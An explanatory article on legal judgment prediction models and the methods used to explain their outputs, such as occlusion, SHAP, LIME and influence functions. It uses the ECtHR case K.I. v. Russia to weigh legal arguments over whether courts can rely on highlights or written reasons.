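# Explaining legal judgment prediction models, and whether courts can trust the explanations

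## What judgment predictors do and what it means to explain one

Legal judgment prediction, also called legal outcome prediction or case outcome classification, is the task of predicting a court's decision from the text of a case. Researchers have tried it since at least the 1960s, and *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) counts more than 150 papers from the previous ten years. Most current systems use machine learning. A program processes thousands of decided cases, each paired with its outcome, and adjusts its internal numbers until it can predict the outcomes of other cases. Companies sell related tools to lawyers. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (Greco and Tagarelli, 2023) lists, for example, Blue J Legal's predictor for tax litigation, which can speed up settlement talks.

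A lawyer who is told only that an application has an 80% chance of success will want to know why, and a judge or a losing party has even more reason to ask. A second line of research therefore tries to explain the predictions, but people disagree about how useful those explanations are to a court.

### One case, from application to judgment

The European Court of Human Rights case *K.I. v. Russia* (2017) concerned a Tajik man living in Russia. Tajikistan charged him in his absence with belonging to an extremist religious movement, and in November 2013 Russia arrested him and held him while it considered extradition. A district court extended his detention twice. He appealed both times, and the Moscow City Court took 49 and then 79 days to dismiss the appeals. In October 2014 prosecutors refused the extradition. The authorities released him, rearrested him the same day for a migration offence,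 and obtained an order to expel him. He argued throughout that he risked ill-treatment in Tajikistan, but the district court called the claim speculative.

The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. K.I. applied to it in August 2014. Most applications go no further than a check of formal criteria. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues report in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that in 2020 the Court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible and decided 1,901 by judgment. K.I.'s application passed the check, and in January 2015 the Court "communicated" the case to the Russian government, a step at which it normally sends the state a summary of the facts and a list of questions. In November 2017, seven judges held that expelling K.I. would breach Article 3, the ban on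 torture and inhuman treatment. They found that his detention pending extradition had been lawful under Article 5 § 1, but that the slow appeals breached Article 5 § 4, the right to a speedy review of detention. They saw no need to examine separately his complaint under Article 13 that Russia offered no effective remedy.

A typical ECtHR predictor receives only the facts section of such a judgment. In K.I., this section consists of sixteen numbered paragraphs of arrests, orders and appeals. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) prints the text given to its model, which omits much that mattered to the judges, including the reports of torture in Tajikistan, the earlier judgments against Russia on similar removals, and the reason for the slow appeals. A translation agency had taken 35 and 70 days over the papers, and the judges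 held Russia responsible because its own courts had hired the agency. From the facts section, a predictor could identify the Article 5 § 4 breach only by calculating the delays from two pairs of dates.

The model outputs a probability for each article of the Convention and reports those that score high enough. For K.I., it reported Article 3 and missed Article 5. It also selected three paragraphs as its grounds: two in which Russian courts brushed aside the ill-treatment claim and one in which the migration authorities refused him refugee status.

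### Alleged violations and violations found

That model predicted which articles the applicant *alleged* Russia had violated, not which violations the Court *found*. Chalkidis and colleagues chose this target because it is easier to predict. The facts alone usually show what an applicant will complain of, whereas the Court's decision depends heavily on earlier case law. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four versions of the task.

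| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer for *K.I. v. Russia* |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | Facts | Yes |
| Violations alleged | Facts | Articles 3 and 5 |
| Violations found | Facts | Articles 3 and 5 |
| Violations found, given the allegations | Facts, plus "Articles 3 and 5 alleged" | Articles 3 and 5 |

These answers are less detailed than the judgment. In practice, "alleged" covers only the articles that the European Court of Human Rights discussed and ruled on, so it leaves out K.I.'s Article 13 complaint. The Court's official summary line records no violation of Article 5 on the lawfulness of detention, but a violation on the speed of review. A label for whole articles can only record that Article 5 was violated.

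The choice of task also affects what an explanation can reveal. Santosh and colleagues compare predicting allegations to sorting texts by topic, because facts about police beatings suggest Article 3 and facts about expropriation suggest the protection of property. They also found that, for a few common articles, the Court usually finds a violation once an applicant has alleged one. A model can therefore predict violations well by recognising the topic and guessing "violated". An accurate explanation of that model would point to the words that gave away the topic and would not show why the state lost. Giving the model the list of allegations removes the need to identify the topic and puts the model closer to the position of the judges, who know what the applicant has alleged.

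Five collections of cases supply most of the evidence on explanations:

- The ECtHR dataset of Chalkidis and colleagues holds about 11,000 cases in English, with articles alleged and found, and for 50 test cases it includes an expert rationale, meaning the passages a lawyer marked as grounds.
- LexGLUE, a benchmark of legal language tasks, contains about 11,000 ECtHR cases restricted to ten articles.
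- India's ILDC (Indian Legal Documents Corpus) takes cases from the Supreme Court of India and asks whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal.
- China's CAIL2018 has more than two million criminal cases and asks for the charge, the applicable law and the prison term.
- The Swiss corpus draws on the Federal Supreme Court's decisions in German, French and Italian and asks whether the court approved or dismissed the request.

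### Forecasting

The facts section of an ECtHR judgment can carry traces of the outcome that a model is meant to predict. Court staff draft it during the proceedings and finalise it only after the judges have decided, so the outcome can influence which events they keep or drop. K.I.'s facts section mentions a ruling of November 2015, ten months after the Court communicated the case and more than a year after he applied.

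Medvedeva and colleagues proposed a strict definition of forecasting: predicting a decision from documents that existed before it. For the ECtHR, those documents are usually the summaries the Court sends to governments when it communicates a case. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website that uses those summaries to forecast the outcomes of pending cases. Using text written or finalised with the judgment is classification, even if the paper's title calls it prediction. Only 12 of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed used data suited to forecasting.

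Medvedeva and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on both types of document, for the same cases, to predict whether the Court found any violation. On cases decided in 2019, the best model scored 0.92 out of 1 with facts from the judgments and 0.64 with communicated summaries. (The score, macro-F1, is higher when a model finds more of the cases in each class and wrongly assigns fewer cases to it.) On the 2020 cases, that model scored lower with facts from the judgments (0.56) than with the summaries (0.60), and the researchers could not explain why. In the four earlier test years, models using facts from the judgments scored much higher.

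### How a model gets from text to prediction

Most judgment predictors use one of two designs. The older design builds on BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then updates each token's numbers with a weighted mix of the others', so "detention" gets different numbers next to "extended" than next to "unlawful". Developers first train BERT to predict hidden words in large amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tune it on labelled cases.

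BERT takes at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words), but the facts of an ECtHR judgment average about 2,000 words. A hierarchical BERT therefore encodes each paragraph separately as a list of numbers. A second, much smaller network then adjusts each paragraph's numbers based on the other paragraphs, so K.I.'s rearrest can count differently because his release came just before it. The model merges these lists into a single list for the whole case, and a final layer turns that list into probabilities.

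Such a model may still not cover the whole case. Chalkidis and colleagues' version takes up to 50 paragraphs of 256 words each. Medvedeva and colleagues used only the first eight paragraphs, at 128 tokens each. In K.I.'s case, that cut-off would fall just after his second detention appeal, before the first mention of ill-treatment.

The newer design is a prompted language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, which does not need to be trained on labelled judgments. A user pastes in the facts with an instruction, such as to list the articles the Court will find violated and give reasons. The model generates a reply one token at a time, each token depending on the prompt and the reply so far. Its prediction is text, and so is any probability the user asks for, although a developer with enough access can also read off the probability the model assigned to the word "yes". Many of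 these models also produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Old cases are a doubtful test of these models, because a model whose training data included the 2017 judgment may be reproducing the outcome of K.I.'s case from that data.

### What an explanation claims

The usual explanations for a classifier like hierarchical BERT identify parts of the input. An attribution scores each word or passage by how much it changed the prediction. A rationale is a set of passages selected as the grounds, like the three paragraphs for K.I. A prompted model can instead write paragraphs of legal argument, which look much more like what a court writes.

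The resemblance is misleading because a judge's reasons have a different purpose, which is to justify the outcome. When the Strasbourg judges wrote that Russia must answer for the translation agency's delays, they were arguing that the facts and the law made the outcome right. A reader can test that argument by checking the facts and the law. If it later emerged that Russia's long record of losing such cases had swayed one of the judges, that would be something of a scandal, but their argument would be no better or worse.

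An explanation of a model's prediction is a claim that certain passages or considerations caused it. Changing them and running the model again tests that claim. An explanation can be true without justifying the prediction. In one older ECtHR dataset, Santosh and colleagues found that the single word "represented" closely tracked the outcome label, because the dataset counted inadmissible cases as non-violations, and the facts sections of those cases open with a stock sentence about the applicant that other cases put elsewhere. The word is a confounder in the broad sense: a feature that predicts the outcome in the data but has no legal bearing on it. If a model relied on "represented", an accurate explanation would have to highlight it.

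Four separate questions follow, and a good answer to one guarantees nothing about the rest.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what produced the prediction, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. The highlighted word "represented" would pass the first test but badly fail the second. An explanation is legally sound if the grounds it states would justify the outcome in law. It should also be stable, so changing K.I.'s year of birth from 1980 to 1981 should not change the grounds given in his case.

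Plausibility and legal soundness are the easiest pair to confuse, and K.I.'s case shows the difference. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the Court will find a breach of Article 5, and highlights the paragraphs in which the district court orders and extends his detention. Most readers would find this explanation convincing, and Chalkidis and colleagues rightly name those paragraphs as clear signs of an Article 5 *allegation*. But the judges held that this detention was lawful and found the breach in the slow appeals, which are described in the paragraphs in between. The explanation would therefore be wrong in law, even though the prediction was correct. This is a reason for some caution about the common shortcut of using marks for allegations to assess explanations of violations found. Santosh and colleagues reuse the lawyer's marks in this way, on the stated hypothesis that the same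 passages matter for both.

### Two basic measures of faithfulness

An explanation's faithfulness depends on how the model reached its prediction, so nobody can judge it by reading the explanation alone. The standard tests delete text from the input and measure how the predicted probability changes. For example, a model might give "violation" a probability of 0.80 on the full facts, 0.70 on the explanation's selected passages alone, and 0.60 on the facts with those passages removed.

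Sufficiency is how nearly the selected passages alone reproduce the prediction. Researchers usually report it as a gap, the full-text probability minus the probability on the passages alone:

0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10

A small gap is good, because it means the passages carry most of what the model needed. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the passages are gone:

0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

A large number is good here because it means the model depended on those passages and could not fully replace them with the rest of the text.

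Papers report sufficiency in opposite directions, so a reader comparing two of them has to check whether lower or higher is better in each. Chalkidis and colleagues report the gap itself, so lower is better. Others convert the gap into a score where higher is better, for instance by subtracting it from one, which turns 0.10 into 0.90.

The two measures can also rank explanations differently. K.I.'s fear of ill-treatment appears in four paragraphs. Suppose a second rationale contains only one of them and scores 0.78 alone, while the remaining text still scores 0.75 because the other three repeat the point. Its sufficiency gap is 0.02, better than the first rationale's 0.10, but its comprehensiveness is 0.05, worse than the first's 0.20. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible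 between these two measures and a third common one. They argue that "accurately represents the model" leaves open what the explanation claims, so anyone who chooses a measure has to justify it for the intended use.

People disagree about what courts should require of judgment predictors. Some would require every predictor to highlight the facts behind its prediction. Others would judge a system by the written reasons it produces, much as an appeal court judges a ruling. A stricter group would admit only models with explanation by construction, where the stated grounds are a step in the model's own calculation. Sceptics would test how well the predictor performs, and on which cases, instead of requiring explanations. Others, including Medvedeva and McBride, would keep predictors out of judges' decisions altogether.

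## The case for requiring a predictor to show the facts it relied on

The case for highlights starts from ordinary court procedure, in which a party may respond to the material a judge considers and a higher court may check whether the judge used it properly. A probability alone gives the party little to respond to and the higher court little to check. If a predictor had given the judges in *K.I. v. Russia* a low probability of a breach of Article 5, K.I.'s lawyer could have replied only that the number was wrong. If it had also highlighted the paragraphs on his detention but not the ones on his slow appeals, the lawyer could have pointed to the omission.

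### Contesting and reviewing a prediction

Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that American judges should demand explanations of the algorithms that come before them. One of her main examples is the risk score, which predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge used a commercial score called COMPAS, which rated the defendant, Loomis, a high risk. Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, partly because he could not check its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but required warnings about COMPAS's limits in future pre-sentence reports. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but got few answers.

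Deeks gives several reasons for judges to insist on explanations. Statutes often require judges to justify a sentence so that the public can assess it and an appeal court can review it, and judges may feel unable to justify using a score they do not understand. A judge who relies on a flawed tool risks reversal, and unreliable tools damage the courts' reputation. Defence lawyers need to know the grounds for a score to challenge them. Deeks also suggests that explanations may protect judges from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily, though this needs to be tested experimentally.

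A judgment predictor estimates what the judge is about to decide, unlike a risk score, which estimates something the judge cannot know. A busy judge who reads "dismissal, 90%" may look less hard for grounds to rule the other way, and the written reasons would not reveal this. An opponent of the requirement could argue that the judge will give reasons for the same decision anyway, and that an appeal court can review those, but this works only if the prediction had no effect on the judge.

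Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, describe ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria that analyses case law and can predict outcomes. It gives users a general account of how it works but cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction. A litigant might use general information to object to any use of ADELE, for instance because its error rate is too high, but it would not help them show that the system had mishandled their case. For that reason, Metikoš and Van Domselaar think most theories of fair procedure favour explanations of the specific output.

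Metikoš and Van Domselaar distinguish two purposes that contesting a prediction might serve. If the purpose is to catch errors, an explanation that misdescribes the model is worse than none, because the litigant will spend time attacking a paragraph that barely affected the prediction. If the purpose is to respect the litigant as someone entitled to take part in the decision, a plausible explanation may be enough, even if it is inaccurate. Defenders of that view point out that parties argue with the reasons a human judge gives, without inspecting the judge's brain. But as Metikoš and Van Domselaar acknowledge, a system that profiles people by ethnicity could then come with an explanation that shows no bias.

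The main purpose of highlights must be to help catch errors. Unlike a judge's reasons, a highlighted paragraph does not justify a decision by itself, so it is useful only if it shows the reader what influenced the model's prediction.

Deeks concedes that explanations can be expensive and may expose trade secrets, and that making a model explainable may make it less accurate. Post-hoc highlights avoid the loss of accuracy because they don't change the model. She would let courts decide case by case which form of explanation suits which audience, rather than asking for highlights in particular. She also sees value in letting people rerun a risk score with altered facts, such as a defendant ten years older or with one fewer arrest.

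Critics reply that few litigants or lawyers have the skill to audit a model, and use the term "transparency fallacy" for the hope that they will. This is a strong objection to disclosing source code but a weaker one to highlighting the facts a model relied on, because even a lawyer who knows no statistics can see that a highlighted passage gives the client's nationality.

### What highlights could expose

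Many researchers who build predictors want explanations for a similar reason. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) warn that current models can rely on legally irrelevant or sensitive features, such as an accused person's race. They tested one such feature, the name of the lower court whose ruling was under appeal. They replaced that name in each Swiss judgment with the names of other courts and reran the predictor.

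The lower court's name averages about seven words in a text of about 350. Across six kinds of model and three languages, swapping the name moved the model's confidence by between 1 and 6 percentage points on average. It also flipped up to about 5% of predictions, in either direction, so the predictions for those appellants depended on the name of the lower court. Stock words such as "represented" can also change predictions. In their Strasbourg study, Santosh and colleagues identified such words and then trained models not to use them.

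Nationality is harder to judge. K.I.'s facts mention Tajikistan repeatedly, and the danger he faced there was central to his case, so a highlight on "Tajikistan" would not by itself show bias. The same highlight would be hard to justify in a dispute about a delayed pension. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, used anonymised cases to study whether Strasbourg predictors rely on demographic information instead of facts relevant to human rights. That kind of check tests a model as a whole, whereas highlights are meant to help a single applicant.

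Even an accurate highlight of the words a model relied on may puzzle the reader. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, whose workings nobody can follow, from nonintuitive ones, which use patterns that make no sense to people. Highlights help only with inscrutability. A lawyer who saw "represented" highlighted would not know why the word mattered until someone worked out how the researchers had labelled inadmissible cases.

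### Five ways to compute a highlight

Suppose a hierarchical BERT model gives K.I. a 0.80 probability of winning under Article 3, and his lawyer wants to know which of the text's sixteen paragraphs mattered to the prediction. Researchers commonly use five explanation methods, all of which work on a model that someone else has already trained.

Occlusion is the simplest explanation method. A program deletes one paragraph, runs the model again and subtracts the new probability from the old one. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.65 without the paragraph on K.I.'s refugee claim, that paragraph scores 0.15. A negative score means the paragraph lowered the predicted probability. In the Swiss study, Santosh and colleagues removed between one and four sentences at a time and left no mark of the deletion, so that the text would look natural. Occlusion assumes that the model handles the shortened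 text as it would an ordinary case, and that testing one deletion at a time is enough.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes thousands of copies of the text with random parts missing and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that keep most of the original. The formula is a starting value plus a fixed amount for each word or passage that is present, and these fixed amounts are the scores. LIME assumes that the model behaves roughly like such a sum for texts close to the original.

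**SHAP** (Shapley Additive Explanations), from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding K.I.'s paragraphs to an empty page one at a time and noting how much the probability changes as each arrives. A paragraph's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of arrival:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

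Here v(S) is the model's probability when it receives only the passages in set S, and n is the number of passages. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out passage i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the passages in which exactly those in S come before i. The values add up to the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on an empty text. Sixteen paragraphs form 65,536 sets, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them. SHAP also assumes that the model's output on a few scattered paragraphs, or on none, is meaningful.

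**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, works on the numbers that represent each token. It starts from a neutral input, such as a row of blank tokens, and moves in small steps towards the numbers for the real text. At every step it computes the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. The score for each number is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the distance it travelled:

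score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between b and x

In this formula, x is the real input, b is the neutral input, and F is the model's output. A token's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers. The result depends on the choice of neutral input, and the path runs through points that correspond to no text, such as one halfway between a blank and "Tajikistan".

**Attention weights** are the proportions in which the model mixes the numbers for its tokens or paragraphs. The model already computes them, so they are easy to obtain. Using them as an explanation assumes that a large weight means a large effect on the outcome, which is doubtful. Later layers may discard what an earlier layer mixed in, and after a few rounds of mixing, the numbers for one paragraph carry information from several others. The weights also do not show whether a paragraph raised or lowered the probability.

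The methods require very different things from the model's owner. The default settings for LIME and SHAP in this table come from *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Access needed | Runs of the model for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Predictions on edited text | 17 for K.I.'s sixteen paragraphs |
| LIME | Predictions on edited text | 5,000 by default |
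| SHAP | Predictions on edited text | 500 by default |
| Integrated gradients | The model's weights | Usually tens to hundreds of steps |
| Attention weights | The model's internal numbers | 1 |

A company that sells predictions through an online service usually keeps the weights to itself, so nobody else can use integrated gradients or attention. The other three methods still work but can be slow or expensive. Rawal and colleagues needed an average of 22 minutes on an ordinary laptop for each SHAP explanation of an Indian appeal. These methods also detect little if the service answers only "violation" or "no violation", because most small deletions don't change the answer.

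### When either of two paragraphs is enough

The methods can disagree even when each one works perfectly. Suppose paragraph A says that K.I. told the district court he feared torture, and paragraph B says that he told the migration authorities the same thing. With the other fourteen paragraphs in place, the model gives these probabilities:

| Paragraphs included | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
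| Neither A nor B | 0.40 |
| A only | 0.80 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Occlusion scores a paragraph by comparing the model's output on the full text with its output when that paragraph is deleted. If the output is 0.80 with both paragraphs A and B, or with either one alone, deleting A doesn't change it, so A scores 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. B scores zero for the same reason, and neither gets a highlight.

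The Shapley calculation holds the other fourteen paragraphs fixed and averages A's effect over the two orders in which A and B can be added. Adding A first raises the probability by 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, while adding it after B has no effect. A's average is therefore 0.20, and B's is the same, so together they account for the full rise of 0.40. LIME would give A and B each between 0 and 0.20, depending on how much weight it puts on the copy with both paragraphs missing.

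These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. Occlusion measures whether the prediction would change if one paragraph alone were removed, which an appeal court might want to know if it had just found paragraph A to be false. The Shapley value measures a paragraph's share of the credit for the output, which is more useful to someone asking what the model based its prediction on.

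Picking the wrong method could defeat the purpose of the requirement. Suppose A and B both mention the applicant's nationality, and the model responds to those mentions. Occlusion would show nothing wrong, although the probability halves once both mentions are gone. Deleting them together would expose the problem, but only if somebody thought to try that pair. A court rule requiring vendors to "show the facts the model relied on" would let them choose the method, and therefore which facts are shown. Tests on real models are still needed to establish whether the methods give faithful answers on real judgments.

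### Highlighting what best predicts the output

Rule of Thumb, which Rawal and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes a collection of cases and the predictions the model has already made for them, and finds the words that would best help a reader guess those predictions. It does this without editing the texts.

The method gives every token a score and adds the scores up:

predicted output ≈ F(G + sum of the scores of the visible tokens)

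G is the best guess before reading anything, and F converts the total into a probability. During training, the program repeatedly hides a random selection of tokens and adjusts the scores so that the scores of the remaining tokens still give the best possible guess. A token therefore gets a high score if it is informative regardless of which other tokens are visible. For text, the program calculates each score from the list of numbers that a language model assigns to the token in its context. It uses the same formula for every token instead of storing a score for each word, so it can also score words in a new case. Training on the Indian appeals took about 19 minutes, after which each explanation took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

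Rule of Thumb is fast, but its scores show only association, whereas occlusion and SHAP edit the text and measure how the output changes. Imagine a predictor that ignores nationality but outputs Article 3 whenever a case involves extradition. If most Tajik applicants in the collection were fighting extradition, Rule of Thumb could highlight "Tajik", because the word does help to predict the output. The method is therefore a reasonable way to find suspicious patterns in a closed system, but it provides weak evidence that the system used them. Auditors can also use it to check whether predictions correlate with facts the model never received, such as an applicant's gender. It is also harder for a dishonest developer to manipulate than LIME and SHAP, which can give misleading results if the model behaves differently on edited texts.

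Rawal and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts the outcome of Indian appeals. The model and the data came from *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). The data, called PredEx, are cases in which law students marked the passages responsible for the court's decision. After removing unreliable records and every case the model got wrong, Rawal and colleagues had 502 cases left. They used 401 to train Rule of Thumb and explained the model's predictions in the other 101. They scored the explanations by roughly the chance that a passage the students had marked would rank above one they had not, with longer passages counting for more.

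| Method | Agreement with the law students' marks |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.47 |

All four methods clearly beat chance. The lead over SHAP is small, and it is even smaller on Rawal and colleagues' second measure, which is based on precision and recall (0.77 against 0.76).

The table is limited evidence about contesting predictions. As Rawal and colleagues note, it measures how plausible the explanations are to law students, not how faithful they are to the model. It also leaves out wrong predictions, which are the ones a litigant most needs to contest. That made sense for this comparison, because the students had explained the court's decision and not the model's. The input texts also contain some of the judges' reasoning, which makes the grounds much easier to find than in a bare statement of facts.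 In the tax appeal that Rawal and colleagues print as an example, the input includes the court's conclusion that the sum was not deductible.

For the Indian appeals, Rule of Thumb used the predictor's own internal numbers for each token. An outsider who can't see those numbers would have to use another language model's instead. Rawal and colleagues did this for film reviews that a closed OpenAI model had classified as positive or negative. Agreement with human marks was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for random scores.

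### Tracing a prediction to past cases

In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) accept that predictions must be explained but think highlighting facts is the wrong way to do it. Lawyers have no accepted theory of how single words or sentences affect an outcome, and they argue by comparing the case with earlier ones rather than by underlining facts. The judges in K.I., for instance, relied on earlier judgments against Russia over similar removals. Valvoda and Cotterell therefore look for the past cases that shaped a prediction, which can only be cases in the model's training data.

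The direct way to measure a past case's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and see how the prediction changes. With more than 8,000 training cases, that would mean more than 8,000 rounds of training. Valvoda and Cotterell instead use influence functions, a shortcut that Koh and Liang published in 2017. It estimates what would happen if one old case counted very slightly more in training:

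influence of z on z′ = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is the old case, z′ is the new one, and ℓ is the model's loss, which measures how wrong it is about a case. ∇ℓ(z) is the direction in which the old case pulls the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. H⁻¹ adjusts that pull for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. ∇ℓ(z′) is how sensitive the error on the new case is to changes in the weights. If the result is negative, giving the old case more weight in training would make the model more accurate on the new one. The calculation needs the model's weights and training data, so in practice only the developer, or someone with the developer's cooperation, can run it.

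Valvoda and Cotterell used ECtHR judgments to compare these scores with the precedents that mattered in law. They defined precedent narrowly, as the cases a judgment cites, and broadly, as every earlier case in which the applicant claimed a breach of the same articles. They also separated precedents that judges applied, reaching the same outcome, from those that judges distinguished, finding a relevant difference and deciding the other way.

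The strongest correlation between influence and precedent was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It appeared under the broad definition, and only between earlier violations and new cases that also ended in a violation. Even at face value, this is weak evidence of legal reasoning, because any classifier should learn most from past examples with the same label. For cases the judges had cited, the correlation never exceeded 0.013.

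That second figure is less bad than it looks, because judges cite few cases. Applied precedents with a violation made up about 2,000 of at least 643,000 possible pairs of old and new cases. If the correlation covers all those pairs, even scores that ranked every cited case above all the others would reach only about 0.10, but the models still fell far short of that.

The models did no better with distinguished precedents, where every correlation lay between −0.03 and 0.02. More accurate models did not match the judges more closely either. The most accurate of the four had an overall correlation of 0.085, against 0.137 for the least accurate. Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the models use precedent differently from human judges. Another possible explanation is that the shortcut gives inaccurate estimates of which cases were influential, because it extrapolates from a tiny change in one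 case's weight. But their conclusion is hardly surprising, since the models learned only from facts and outcomes, without the passages in which judges discuss earlier cases.

A litigant could still challenge a list of influential cases more easily than highlights, because lawyers already know how to argue that an earlier case is different. Based on these results, though, K.I.'s lawyer would mostly be distinguishing cases that no judge had cited.

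## The case for judging a system by the written reasons it gives

Lawyers read the reasons in a human judge's judgment and appeal if those reasons are bad. They don't ask for a list of the past cases that shaped the judge's thinking. Some scholars would treat a prediction model the same way, and assess it by whether its written reasons would survive an appeal.

The law already judges officials by the reasons they give. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, notes that most legal systems require public bodies to explain their decisions. In Europe, this "duty to give reasons" requires officials to state the legal basis of a decision, but not the thought process that led them to it.

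Esposito (2021) gives this view a theoretical basis in *Transparency versus explanation*, arguing that machines can explain decisions the way people do. People who explain a decision make a new statement, usually worked out after deciding, that helps the listener make sense of it. They don't describe their neurons. A machine's explanation likewise need not disclose the calculation, which in deep learning may be beyond human understanding, as long as it gives listeners what they need to exercise some control.

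Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, go further, arguing that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters. Even if an official's real motive is arbitrary, the law still determines whether the stated reasons are valid. People also tend to invent tidy explanations for what they have done, which is partly why the law requires reasons that someone else can review.

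Two proposed tests would judge a system by its written reasons. In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues suggest an "administrative Turing test", which would hold a machine's explanations to the standard the law already sets for human officials. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) would in principle accept an AI judge if its opinions regularly won writing competitions against human judges and it was secure against hacking.

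Written reasons are easier for the losing side to challenge than highlights, which don't explain why a paragraph mattered. Suppose a system had written, in K.I.'s case, that 49 and 79 days were too long to decide his appeals and that Russia was responsible for its translators. Russia's lawyers could have attacked both points in terms they use every day, without access to the model.

### Who answers for the reasons

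Sarid and Ben-Zvi, whose 2023 paper Slosser and Olsen quote, object that administrative law is concerned with the reasons a decision-maker actually considered. A person can ask an official for those reasons and hold the official to the answer. Slosser and Olsen reply that the law is concerned with the institution's reasons, not any one person's. This fairly describes a letter from a benefits office, but it assumes that an institution takes responsibility for the reasons given, and nobody does so for a predictor's reasons until someone adopts them.

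A judge is answerable for the reasons in a judgment. A higher court can reverse it, and other lawyers will criticise it by name. The reasons also commit the court in later cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out, courts give their past decisions special weight, whereas people don't normally feel bound to decide something the way they did last time. For example, when the Strasbourg judges held Russia responsible for a translation agency's delays, they made it harder to excuse another government for delays by its contractor.

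*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes the usual expectation that judges deliberate more and follow the law more strictly when they must write reasons and are accountable for them. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) likewise lists better decisions among the legal purposes of giving reasons. A language model faces no consequences for stating a bad rule, and it has no record of the rules it stated in earlier cases unless someone supplies one. But many judicial decisions come with few reasons or none, as Katz and Zamir also note, so the human standard is lower than this contrast may suggest.

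Esposito raises a different objection to her own view. Legal arguments are usually open to more than one reasonable reading, and this ambiguity lets people contest them. She worries that machines explain too much and too precisely, so a litigant could point out a formal error but not dispute an interpretation. This objection fits programs that build arguments from formal rules, but it fits language models poorly because they easily write vague legal prose. Her deeper point is that an algorithm doesn't mean anything by its text, so a litigant has no interpretation to challenge.

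The view can be defended against these replies if three conditions are met, but most research so far has focused on generating the text rather than on meeting them. First, a judge or official has to adopt the reasons and defend them on appeal, which would also supply the missing interpreter. Second, the system has to apply its own rules consistently. If it writes that 79 days is too long to decide an appeal against detention, it should find a breach for the next applicant who waits 79 days in similar circumstances, and someone has to test it on such cases. Third, whoever scores the reasons must be able to tell sound law from a convincing imitation.

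### Writing the court's view

Chinese criminal judgments contain a passage called the court view, in which the court names the charge and explains why the facts support it. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Charge Predictions for Criminal Cases*, trained a model to write the explanatory part:

ŷ = argmax P(y | x, v)

Here x is the facts, v is the charge and y is any possible text. The model searches for ŷ, the most probable text given the facts and the charge. The charge is an input, so a judge or another program has already chosen it. *Event Grounded Criminal Court View Generation with Cooperative (Large) Language Models* (2024) adds a step that extracts the main events from the facts before generating the text, but it still takes the charge as an input. The model in *ShiZhi* (2025) receives only the facts and an instruction to act as a judge, so it has to supply the charge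 as well.

In *Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2021), Huang, Shen and colleagues trained one model to output the law article, the charge, the sentence and the court view (the written reasons) in sequence, with each part depending on those before it. Of the several orders they tried, the best put the court view last. Putting it before the sentence made the predicted sentences much worse, because mistakes in the long text carried over.

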